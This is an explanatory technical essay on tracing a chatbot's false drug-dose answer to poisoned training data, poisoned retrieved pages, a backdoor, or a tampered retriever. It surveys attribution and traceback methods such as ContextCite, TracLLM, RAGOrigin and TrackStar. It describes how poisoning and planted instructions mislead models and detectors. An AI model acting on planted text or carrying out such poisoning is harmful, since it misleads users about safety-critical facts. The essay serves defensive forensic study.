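Suppose a system gives the false dose with the following probabilities. The figures are invented, and the "clean" documents don't mention the maximum dose.

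| | Clean documents | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Poisoned weights | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If only the documents are poisoned, cleaning them lowers the probability of the false answer from 0.90 to 0.02. The clean system still gives that answer 2 times in 100, so about 2 of every 90 false answers from the poisoned system would probably have occurred without the poisoning.

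If both the weights and the documents are poisoned, cleaning either one alone lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.90, while cleaning both lowers it to 0.02. The answer is overdetermined because either poisoned source is enough to make it likely. The same documents would raise a clean model's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, so an investigator who cleaned only the documents would wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

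Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, call a passage necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without it, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer with that passage as its only context. In the doubly poisoned system, each source is sufficient for the false dose and neither is necessary. Deleting a passage doesn't delete what the model has learned, so attribution scores based on removal can be near zero even for a passage that supports the answer.

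An investigator could divide responsibility between the documents and the weights by averaging. Cleaning the documents lowers the probability by 0.05 if it is done first and by 0.88 if the weights have already been cleaned, for an average of 0.465. The weights get the same share. But neither repair would lower the probability by 0.465. A search provider that removed the page would see almost no improvement until the developer also retrained the model, and vice versa.

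The definition applies to one claim at a time, because a model answering a question about a drug can take the dose from memory and the side effects from a document. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) scores knowledge from memory and knowledge from the document separately within each response.

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) defines memory more simply, as whatever the model answers without supplied context, whether true or false. This definition is practical because applying it doesn't require access to the training data. But it doesn't distinguish a planted claim from an accidental error, and it describes what the model can recall, which may not be what the model used when given a document.

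### Asking again with search switched off

Many users unknowingly apply this simpler definition when they switch search off and repeat the question. If the chatbot still says "200 mg", they blame its training, and if it doesn't, they blame a web page. Both conclusions rest on several assumptions.

Switching search off may not remove the claim from the context, because it could still be in a saved memory, earlier in the conversation or in the question itself. A tester should start a new conversation with memory off and ask for the maximum dose without mentioning 200 mg.

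The tester also has to assume that turning search off changes nothing else. The product could switch to different instructions, or even a different model, and an ordinary user wouldn't see this. Leaving search on and telling the model to ignore the results is a poor substitute. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence beside each of 100 factual questions and told five models to answer from their own knowledge. They still gave the false answer at rates of 6% (GPT-5.5), 8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 12% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 51% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 71% (DeepSeek V3).

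A model probably uses its memory differently when it has documents than when it doesn't. Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that models suppress what they know whenever there is other text in the context, even irrelevant text (*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, 2025). Fu, Shahgir and colleagues also report that being better at finding information in the context can interfere with recall (*Harnessing the Unseen*, 2026). A chatbot might therefore take "200 mg" from a page when search is on and from its weights when search is off.

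The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model gives its memorised answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. Asking a direct question instead of having the model complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change how often it gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Because every prompt contained a false statement, this figure doesn't measure the search-off test itself, but it is a good reason to try several wordings.

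A single reply is weak evidence of how often a model gives an answer. A clean model that gives the false dose only 2% of the time still has a 33% chance of giving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰). The tester therefore needs to count how often the false dose appears with search on and with search off.

If the false answer persists with search off, the weights can produce it without the documents, but the documents may be poisoned too. When only the weights are poisoned, the invented system gives the false dose with probability 0.90 whether search is on or off. When both sources are poisoned, turning search off lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.90. Telling these two patterns apart reliably would take more than 400 answers in each condition. A persistent false answer also doesn't show that anyone planted the claim, since models make errors even without poisoning.

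If the false answer disappears when search is turned off, something that search retrieved was necessary for it. The weights may still be poisoned. The model may give a dose only when it has a source, or the retrieved page may have triggered a backdoor.

Neither result shows what a clean model would have said after reading the same pages. Trinh and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they had both the original of each model and a copy they had finetuned on known documents. An outside auditor can rarely get clean weights. The closest substitute is usually to give the same pages to an older model, trained before the claim first appeared. If it also answers "200 mg", the pages are enough to produce that answer in that model. But an older model may follow documents more or less readily than the current one, and published cutoff dates are too inexact to guarantee that its weights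 are clean.

### Backdoors, trusted outlets and poisoned retrievers

In some cases the two interventions give results that are harder to interpret. The probabilities in this table are again invented.

| What is wrong | As found | Documents removed | Language model's weights cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dose in the weights only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False dose in the documents only | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
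| False dose in both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Backdoor in the weights, trigger on a page | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model trained to trust one outlet | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Poisoned retriever that fetches a false page | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Frequent error with no attacker | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When a retrieved page contains the trigger for a backdoor, the answer depends on both the page and the poisoned weights, and removing either one stops it. The search-off test gives the same result here as for an ordinary false page, so a tester who relied on it would miss the backdoor. However, the page that triggers a backdoor need not mention 200 mg. If the claim disappears when search is off, but an auditor can't find it in anything the model retrieved, a backdoor is one possible explanation.

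An attacker might instead train a model to favor a particular outlet over other sources. The weights would contain no false dose, but if the outlet published one, the model would give it instead of the dose in the official leaflet. Removing that page would correct this answer, but the model would still favor the outlet's later articles.

Clean weights are harder to define in this case, because ordinary training already leaves models with preferences among sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, product or organisation. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Eleven of the models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to both named individuals and social media users. Just repeating a claim from a less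 credible source could reverse the preference. Finetuning reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences, so training can change how a model weighs its sources. The researchers didn't try to make a model trust a single outlet. The 0.30 in the table is for an ordinary model that reads both the outlet's page and the leaflet, and a different ordinary model would give a different figure.

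A retriever also has weights, and an attacker could poison those instead of the language model's, so that the retriever ranks a false page about Zelvorin first. The language model then behaves normally and repeats what it reads. If we consider only the language model, the answer came from a document. But the document was in the context only because someone had tampered with the retriever's training. Replacing the retriever would fix the problem, but retraining the language model would not. An investigator therefore has to say which component's weights they mean.

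The definition also has to allow for ordinary errors. *LUMOS* (2026) classifies what a model knows by whether the information was in its training data and whether the model answers accurately. A model that was trained on the correct leaflet and still says "200 mg" has failed to recall or express the correct dose, while one that never saw the leaflet may be guessing. In either case the error can survive both interventions, because there is no planted text to remove. An auditor who can't clean the weights can ask the model about equally obscure medicines. If it gets their doses wrong just as often, there is less reason to suspect an attack on Zelvorin.

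The interventions can't show whether an error was deliberate. If a pharmacist mistypes 20 mg as 200 mg on a website and a chatbot repeats the error, the answer came from a document, just as it would have if an attacker had written the page.

### When memory and a document disagree

So far the clean documents have not mentioned the dose. But a model that learned the false dose of 200 mg may retrieve the correct leaflet, or a model that learned the right dose may retrieve a false page. Researchers call such cases knowledge conflicts, and usually study them by giving a model a statement that contradicts what it would otherwise answer.

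Recent models nearly always follow a document when it is the only one they are given. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without a document, these models often failed to give the right answer (GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right), but GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the false sentence almost as often on well-known subjects as on obscure ones.

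The models adopted the false answer less often when they had already given their own. When GPT-5.5 answered first and then read that a new source disagreed, it switched to the false answer 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.0% for well-known ones. Claude's figures were almost the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the model that never recommended a planted product in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the models in Chen's tests could check other search results, while the models in Jeripity Venkata's test had a single sentence and nothing to check it against. A high rate of following documents in a test like Jeripity Venkata's doesn't predict how often a search product will repeat false claims from a web page.

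In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell good information from bad. They gave 27 somewhat older models multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics, along with a correct or incorrect claim from a document or a user. When a model's original answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the questions and the claim's source. When its original answer was right, it kept that answer against an incorrect claim only 31% to 41% of the time. The models resisted claims from users slightly better than claims from documents.

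How much a model relies on memory rather than context varies between models and between prompts for the same model. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to rely more on memory. Post-training reduced how often the Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer by an average of 12.7 percentage points, but increased it by 20.9 points for the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Replacing the bare false statement in the context with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the context.

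*Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between a model's memory and a document had little effect on tasks that need hardly any knowledge but substantially hurt performance on tasks that need a lot.

These studies tested models that had already been trained. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find out where the balance between memory and document comes from. They used biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They then showed the models a biography with altered details and recorded whether the models gave the original detail or the altered one.

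When each training document mentioned a person's details only once, the models learned to recall those details from memory but not to read them from the context. When documents repeated the details in different words, the models learned both skills, because they could predict the second mention by looking back at the first. However, these models followed the context even when they had learned the fact well.

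Models came to prefer memory over context when the training documents contained a small amount of error. The team altered 1% of the details in the first paragraph about a person and left the later paragraph correct, so copying from the first paragraph sometimes gave the wrong answer. Early in training the models still preferred the context, but they increasingly preferred memory once their recall became more reliable than copying. This shift also made them worse at using the context to answer questions about people they had never seen, and by the end they answered only 31.5% of those questions correctly.

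Making some people much more common than others in the training data, as on the real web, raised that figure to 84.0%. The models still had to use the context for people who rarely appeared in the data. They learned to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people and on the context for the rarest 5%. For rare people, they sometimes followed an altered biography even when they could have recalled the right detail.

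Kim and colleagues found a similar development in Pythia, whose makers published copies saved during pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-weight version gave the memorised answer in 87% of conflicts and the context's answer in 5%. After supervised finetuning on instructions, the figures were 18% and 78%. In Olmo-7B, another open model, the share of memorised answers fell from 55% to 21%. The developer can therefore reverse the balance after pretraining, although the mixed results for Qwen3 and Ministral-3 show that post-training doesn't always shift it in the same direction.

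For an obscure medicine like Zelvorin, these results suggest that the model will usually follow the document, whether it is a false page or the official leaflet. An attacker who repeated "200 mg" often enough in the training data might make the model more likely to keep that figure even when it reads the leaflet. The experiments with invented biographies used small models and simple facts, so they don't show how many repetitions that would take in a commercial chatbot.

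## Tracing an answer to a passage or to training data

The search-off test treats all retrieved pages as one source and all the training data as another. Attribution methods are more specific. Context attribution scores how much each passage in the context contributed to an answer, and training data attribution estimates which training documents contributed. With both, an investigator could in principle identify the web page or the training documents behind "200 mg".

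### Supporting an answer and causing it

A passage supports an answer if it states or implies that answer, and causes the answer if removing the passage would make the answer less likely. A passage can do one without the other, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues explain in *ContextCite* (2024). If a model misreads "20.0 mg" in Zelvorin's official leaflet as 200 mg, the leaflet caused the answer without supporting it. A model might also learn "200 mg" in training and then link to a page with the same figure, which supports the answer but may have had no effect on it.

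Developers usually train or prompt chatbots to cite pages that support what they say, so a link is weak evidence that the page caused the answer. Asking the model afterwards which passages it relied on isn't much more reliable. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted text that made Llama 3.1 8B give wrong answers, then asked the model to cite the passages behind them. When the planted text was PoisonedRAG's false passages, 61% to 74% of the passages the model cited were planted ones, compared with only 21% to 25% when the planted text was instructions to the model. An attacker can also instruct the model to cite something else.

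### Deleting passages at random

ContextCite, developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, looks for what caused an answer by deleting parts of the context and measuring how the answer changes. It usually treats each sentence as a separate part.

1. Keep each sentence in the context with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability, f, that the model now gives to its original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new one.
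3. Convert f to log-odds, g = log(f / (1 − f)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, and log-odds have no such limits.
4. Repeat this with other random deletions, then fit a linear model that predicts g from which sentences were present.

The linear model is

g ≈ b + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted, b is a constant, and sᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called lasso, minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|s₁| + … + |s_d|), which pushes most of the scores to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. It also saves work. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

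The invented system with clean weights from the previous section gives the false dose with probability 0.90 when the poisoned page is in the context and 0.02 when it isn't. The log-odds are 2.2 and −3.9, so the false sentence would score about 6.1 before the penalty shrinks it. A sentence about how to store the tablets would score about zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on contexts with a planted instruction, and it ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also combined the two kinds of attribution by giving Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite had identified as causes of its answer, and asking whether the answer followed from them. An answer is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that caused it don't support it, and the model's checks of its own answers were more accurate with only those sentences than with the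 whole context.

### Several planted passages in a long context

A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time and measures how far the answer's probability falls. It fails when an attacker plants several passages that could each produce the answer alone, because the others still produce it after any one is deleted.

Another simple method is to give the model each passage alone and check how probable the answer is. This fails when the answer depends on two passages together. If one page says adults can take ten Zelvorin tablets a day and another says each tablet contains 20 mg, neither page alone would lead the model to "200 mg".

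Shapley values, a method from game theory, can handle both cases. The investigator adds the passages to an empty context one at a time in a random order, notes how much each one raises the answer's probability, and averages the results over many orders. But with 200 passages, each order takes about 200 model runs.

TracLLM reduces this computation by scoring groups of passages. Suppose the investigator wants the five most important passages out of 200. TracLLM splits the context into eight groups of 25 and computes a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, cuts each in half, and scores the ten halves. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage, so each round scores at most ten groups. To improve accuracy, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth or so of a group's contributions, since a passage may matter only when another passage is already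 in the context. It also runs more than one scoring method and uses the highest score.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on PoisonedRAG, planting five passages in the database for each question and putting 50 retrieved texts in the context. For each method, the table shows what share of the passages it picked out were planted.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds (Natural Questions) |
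|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| Model cites its own sources | 74% | 68% | 61% | 0.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 83% | 74% | 74% | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 87% | 77% | 75% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 144.2 |

TracLLM was the most accurate, but testing each passage alone came within three percentage points and was about 80 times faster on Natural Questions. For an attack like PoisonedRAG, in which each planted passage is written to work by itself, the faster method is nearly as accurate.

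The team also applied TracLLM to a real error that involved no attacker. Google's AI Overviews had advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce, and TracLLM traced the advice to a joke in a Reddit comment.

Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible passage under certain conditions. The investigator must request at least as many passages as are responsible. Either any one of those passages must be enough to produce the answer, or all of them must be necessary. The model must also never give the answer without them. A model that learned "200 mg" in training breaks the last condition, because it can give the false dose with no planted passage in its context.

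### From a wrong answer to the poisoned documents

Tracing within the context covers only what the model read for one answer. The operator of a RAG system also needs to find related poisoned texts still in the database, which could be retrieved next time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics to find them. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system retrieves the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each was written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. It sets aside the texts that the model flags and retrieves replacements until it has five unflagged texts.

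The team tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones.

RAGForensics looks for support, using a language model that only reads each text and judges which answer it favours. A text's statements about itself can mislead that model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, showed this with four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of those poisoned texts on two datasets because instructions inside them misled the model.

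The later paper's own method, RAGOrigin, measures the effect of each text as well as its content. It ranks the whole database by similarity to the question and takes the texts in blocks of five. It gives each block to the model as context and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. The search stops once only half of the blocks tested so far have produced the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts. Each of these texts, u, gets a responsibility score,

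RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

ES is the retriever's similarity score between the text and the question. SC measures how well a small open model predicts the question's words when given the text. GC measures the probability that model assigns to the wrong answer when given the text and the question. The method puts all three on a common scale and averages them. A clustering program then divides the texts into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

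On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the poisoned texts across nine attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. With the flagged texts removed, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of questions in each of the five datasets. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. In tests where attackers knew how RAGOrigin worked and added harmless passages or specially tuned strings to their texts, it still found essentially all of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, with at most 4% false alarms.

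These results all come from cases in which the researchers knew a retrieval attack had succeeded. The clustering step always labels one group as poisoned, so an operator has to decide separately whether an attack occurred. The rule for ending the search also assumes that the model stops giving the wrong answer once it no longer reads poisoned text. If the model had learned "200 mg" in training, it might repeat the figure for many blocks of harmless texts, and the search could continue far into the database.

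To check whether an error comes from the model itself, Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose removing every text that RAGForensics flags and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it. This is more careful than switching search off, since the model keeps its other documents. But if someone had also poisoned the training data, and either attack alone was enough to produce the wrong answer, it would come back and they would wrongly rule out an attack.

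### When the model already knows what the passage says

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that if an answer came from memory, context attribution would give no passage a high score, which would be some indication of the answer's source. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested whether such scores can distinguish memory from context when the context contains both material the model has learned and material that is new to it.

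They finetuned three open models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without documents, finetuning raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. They then built a context for each of 1,987 questions from six passages, three from the finetuning documents and three from a collection left out of finetuning. GPT-4o picked the most relevant passages and joined them, in shuffled order, into one continuous text.

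The team applied four attribution methods: ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal activations for the answer with those for the context. These methods produce only scores, so the team added rules to turn each score into a label of "weights" or "context". The rules share the idea that if deleting a relevant passage hardly changes the answer, the passage's content was presumably already in the model's weights.

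The best result, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, was about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Changing the threshold between the two labels didn't help, because the scores for the two kinds of passage overlapped almost completely.

In the invented Zelvorin system, the false sentence has a deletion score of 6.1 with clean weights. With poisoned weights, the model gives the false dose with probability 0.95 when it reads the page and 0.90 when it doesn't, so the same sentence scores only 0.7. The sentence about storing tablets scores about zero with either set of weights. An investigator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a passage is irrelevant or the model has already learned what it says.

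Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after finetuning. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. The passages and questions were the same, so the rankings changed because of what the model learned during finetuning. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after finetuning, while those from TokenShapley changed little. A developer with a copy of the model from before it learned a claim could look for this drop.

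Another test measured whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and necessary for a model that had not been finetuned. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered all of the accuracy gain from the full context. Deleting those three removed only 44% of the gain, because the remaining passages contained much of the same information. On a combined score for sufficiency, necessity and stable ranking, which ran from 0 to 1, no method exceeded 0.48 on any model.

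The near-chance result is strong evidence against using these scores to choose between the two routes, but the test was hard. It covered only questions that the finetuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. The weights were therefore enough for every answer, and deleting a new passage might have changed as little as deleting a familiar one. The labels also record only which collection a passage came from, and nobody measured whether the model used it. The passages were ordinary technical material that the models learned through finetuning, so a false claim learned in pretraining could behave differently.

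### Estimating the effect of a training document

Since retraining a large model without a suspect document is too expensive, influence functions use calculus to estimate the result from the finished model.

Let L(m) be the model's loss on a training document m, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text. Let L(q) be the loss on the answer under investigation, such as "200 mg" after a question about Zelvorin. The influence of the document on the answer is

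I(m, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m).

∇L(m) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight in the model increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the gradient of the answer's loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction as the weights change.

The formula follows from how the model's weights would change if the document counted slightly more in training. At the end of ideal training, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Giving the document a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(m) to that gradient, so the model's weights must shift by about −εH⁻¹∇L(m) to bring it back to zero. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the answer's loss. A negative result means the document made the answer more probable.

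Suppose a model has a single weight, the document's gradient is −2, the answer's gradient is −1 and the curvature is 4. The influence is −(−1)(1/4)(−2) = −0.5, so the document makes the answer more likely. If the curvature were 40, the influence would be only −0.05, because the rest of the training data would constrain the weight more tightly.

A model with 8 billion weights would have a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer could store. EK-FAC, the approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), replaces it with a simpler curvature matrix for each layer. *Usable XAI* (2024) gives the resulting formula as a sum over layers. Apart from its sign, it is

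Σₗ ∇ₗL(q)ᵀ (Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹ ∇ₗL(m).

Gₗ is the approximate curvature for layer l. The small damping term λₗI, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable in directions where the loss is almost flat. The investigator can compute everything to the left of ∇ₗL(m) once for each answer and reuse it for every training document. Computing the document gradients still takes a lot of processing, and earlier studies of models with billions of weights searched only a small part of the training data for a small number of answers.

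Grosse and colleagues also warn that their analysis covers only pretrained models. It estimates which training texts made a response available to the model before finetuning. It doesn't explain why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another, which is what someone investigating a chatbot's answer about Zelvorin usually wants to know.

### Comparing gradients across a whole training set

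TRAK and TrackStar reduce the computation needed for the search by compressing every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and comparing the lists. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested TRAK by finetuning a language model on Wikipedia abstracts, keeping the questions it answered correctly only after finetuning, and trying to identify the abstracts from which it had learned the answers.

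*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that a method's success in this kind of test depended on how much text it had to search. The paper measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/n over all questions, where n is the position of the first result that states the fact. A perfect score is 1. The paper's version of TRAK scored 0.401 when it had 300 distracting sentences to search for each fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

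Their own method, TrackStar, computes

I(m, q) = Ḡ(m) · Ḡ(q), where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P ∇L(z)/√V and Ḡ(z) = G(z)/‖G(z)‖.

V is an estimate of each weight's typical squared gradient, which the training software already keeps. Dividing by √V stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the comparison. P is a random matrix that compresses the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. R takes the place of the Hessian and also reduces the effect of features common to all the test questions, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". The final division scales every vector to the same magnitude, so a long document doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large. The result is a similarity between −1 and 1.

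The team pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all 365 million passages of that text. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. Gradients for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, divided and compressed in the same way, would take up more than 5,000 terabytes.

For each of 5,415 factual questions, the team checked whether the ten passages that each method ranked highest stated the fact and whether they affected the model. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

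| Method | What it compares | Mean reciprocal rank for stating the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words in common | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | Similarity of meaning | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | Gradients | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

Ordinary keyword search (BM25) was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model. In the smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

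### Why influential documents often don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues found several ways a document can make an answer more likely without stating it. A page that repeats "English" many times can make a model more likely to answer "English" to any question about a language. Other passages match only part of a name. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a living professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the city.

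Some passages supply one step of an inference. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that the writer was born in Amsterdam. A few results were noise, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded. A model may also learn very common facts so early that, by the end of training, passages stating them have very small gradients and their influence no longer shows. Influence and support agreed more closely in larger models and later in training, but they never fully matched.

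The team also traced 1,592 answers that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the supposedly wrong answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the test's answer was "comedian". More often, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

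An investigator could apply this to the Zelvorin case. If the model guessed the dose, the influential documents might be pages about similarly named medicines with a maximum of 200 mg, but if it learned a planted claim, some of them should state that claim about Zelvorin itself. However, the experiment traced ordinary facts and mistakes, so it doesn't show how reliably TrackStar would rank planted comments near the top. If an attacker repeated the claim thousands of times, it might even become harder to trace, for the same reason that very common facts are.

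Keyword search and gradients are best used together. Searching the training data for "Zelvorin" and "200 mg" would quickly show whether it contained the claim. The gradient method could then estimate whether those documents matter to the answer. But that estimate is based on how one extra training step on a document would change the finished model, which may differ from the document's effect during the original training.

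### Matching the exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output through trillions of training tokens without using gradients. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and ranks the documents that contain them. The search uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows. It finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

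Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below that of a competing method, because each new name split a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

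A planted dose would pose the same problem. If the attacker wrote "adults may take up to 200 mg of Zelvorin daily" and the chatbot says "the maximum daily dose of Zelvorin is 200 mg", the two sentences share only fragments. The words "the maximum daily dose of" also appear on many pages about other medicines.

The matching words may not be the ones that contain the claim, either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the moral judgements of OLMo-2-32B, an open model. Few of the model's words came verbatim from the training data. Of those that did, 86% were in its reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a tool that mostly matches the surrounding sentences will be little help in tracing one number in an answer.

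### What an investigator needs for each method

| Method | Where it looks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, TracLLM | Passages in the context | The full context and the probability of the answer. If a company hides the probabilities, TracLLM can compare the wording of new answers instead. |
| RAGForensics | Retrieval database | The database, the retriever and a language model to judge each text |
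| RAGOrigin | Retrieval database | The database, the retriever, the system's model and a small open model |
| Influence functions, TRAK, TrackStar | Training data | The training data and the model's weights |
| OLMoTrace | Training data | The training data, but not the weights |

Someone outside the company that runs a commercial chatbot usually can't see the full context, only the links, and can't search the training data. They can still test the model's behaviour, for instance by checking whether it can continue a suspicious page word for word without searching.

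A developer can run every method on its own model, but the results don't share a scale. A ContextCite score of 6.1 is a change in the log-odds of an answer, while a TrackStar score of 0.2 is the similarity of two gradients, so the developer can't compare them to tell whether a retrieved page or a training document contributed more. It also has to keep the retrieved pages in the prompt when computing the answer's gradient, because the model may use what it learned in training differently without them.

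## Signals inside the model that separate recall from reading

A developer can examine the activations from the run that produced an answer. Deleting passages or switching off search, by contrast, changes the conditions under which the model answers. A "200 mg" copied from a retrieved passage looks the same as one recalled from training, but the computation behind them may differ. If so, a probe could learn to separate the two, much as truth probes try to separate true statements from false ones.

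### Attention heads that read and attention heads that recall

Besides the MLP block described earlier, each layer of most language models contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The output of one head at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at position j and W is a matrix that selects what to pass on. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position i takes from position j. When a model copies a dose from a page, some heads should put most of their attention on "200 mg" in that page. When it recalls the dose, there may be no "200 mg" in the context to copy, so the heads have to use what the model associates with "Zelvorin".

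*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identifies "memory heads" and "context heads" by scoring how much each attention head mattered to the memorised answer and to the answer in the context when the two conflicted, then taking the top 5% for each. It concludes that the two groups may have mutually exclusive roles. In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a probe that can search the activations for any name the researcher marks. They also found that recalled and retrieved knowledge travels between tokens through distinct sets of heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) studied models that replace or supplement attention with another mechanism, and found that all but one also used different heads for recall tasks and reading tasks.

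Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, tested whether such heads affect the answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with a false document and questions with no document, and calculated how much each of its 1,024 heads contributed to the answer. They selected the 100 heads most specific to each condition. Disabling 20 of the relevant heads reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and condition, while disabling random heads had hardly any effect.

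The separation was incomplete, however. Disabling the memory heads did little harm when the model had a document, but disabling the context heads hurt its answers even without one, probably because those heads also help the model process the question.

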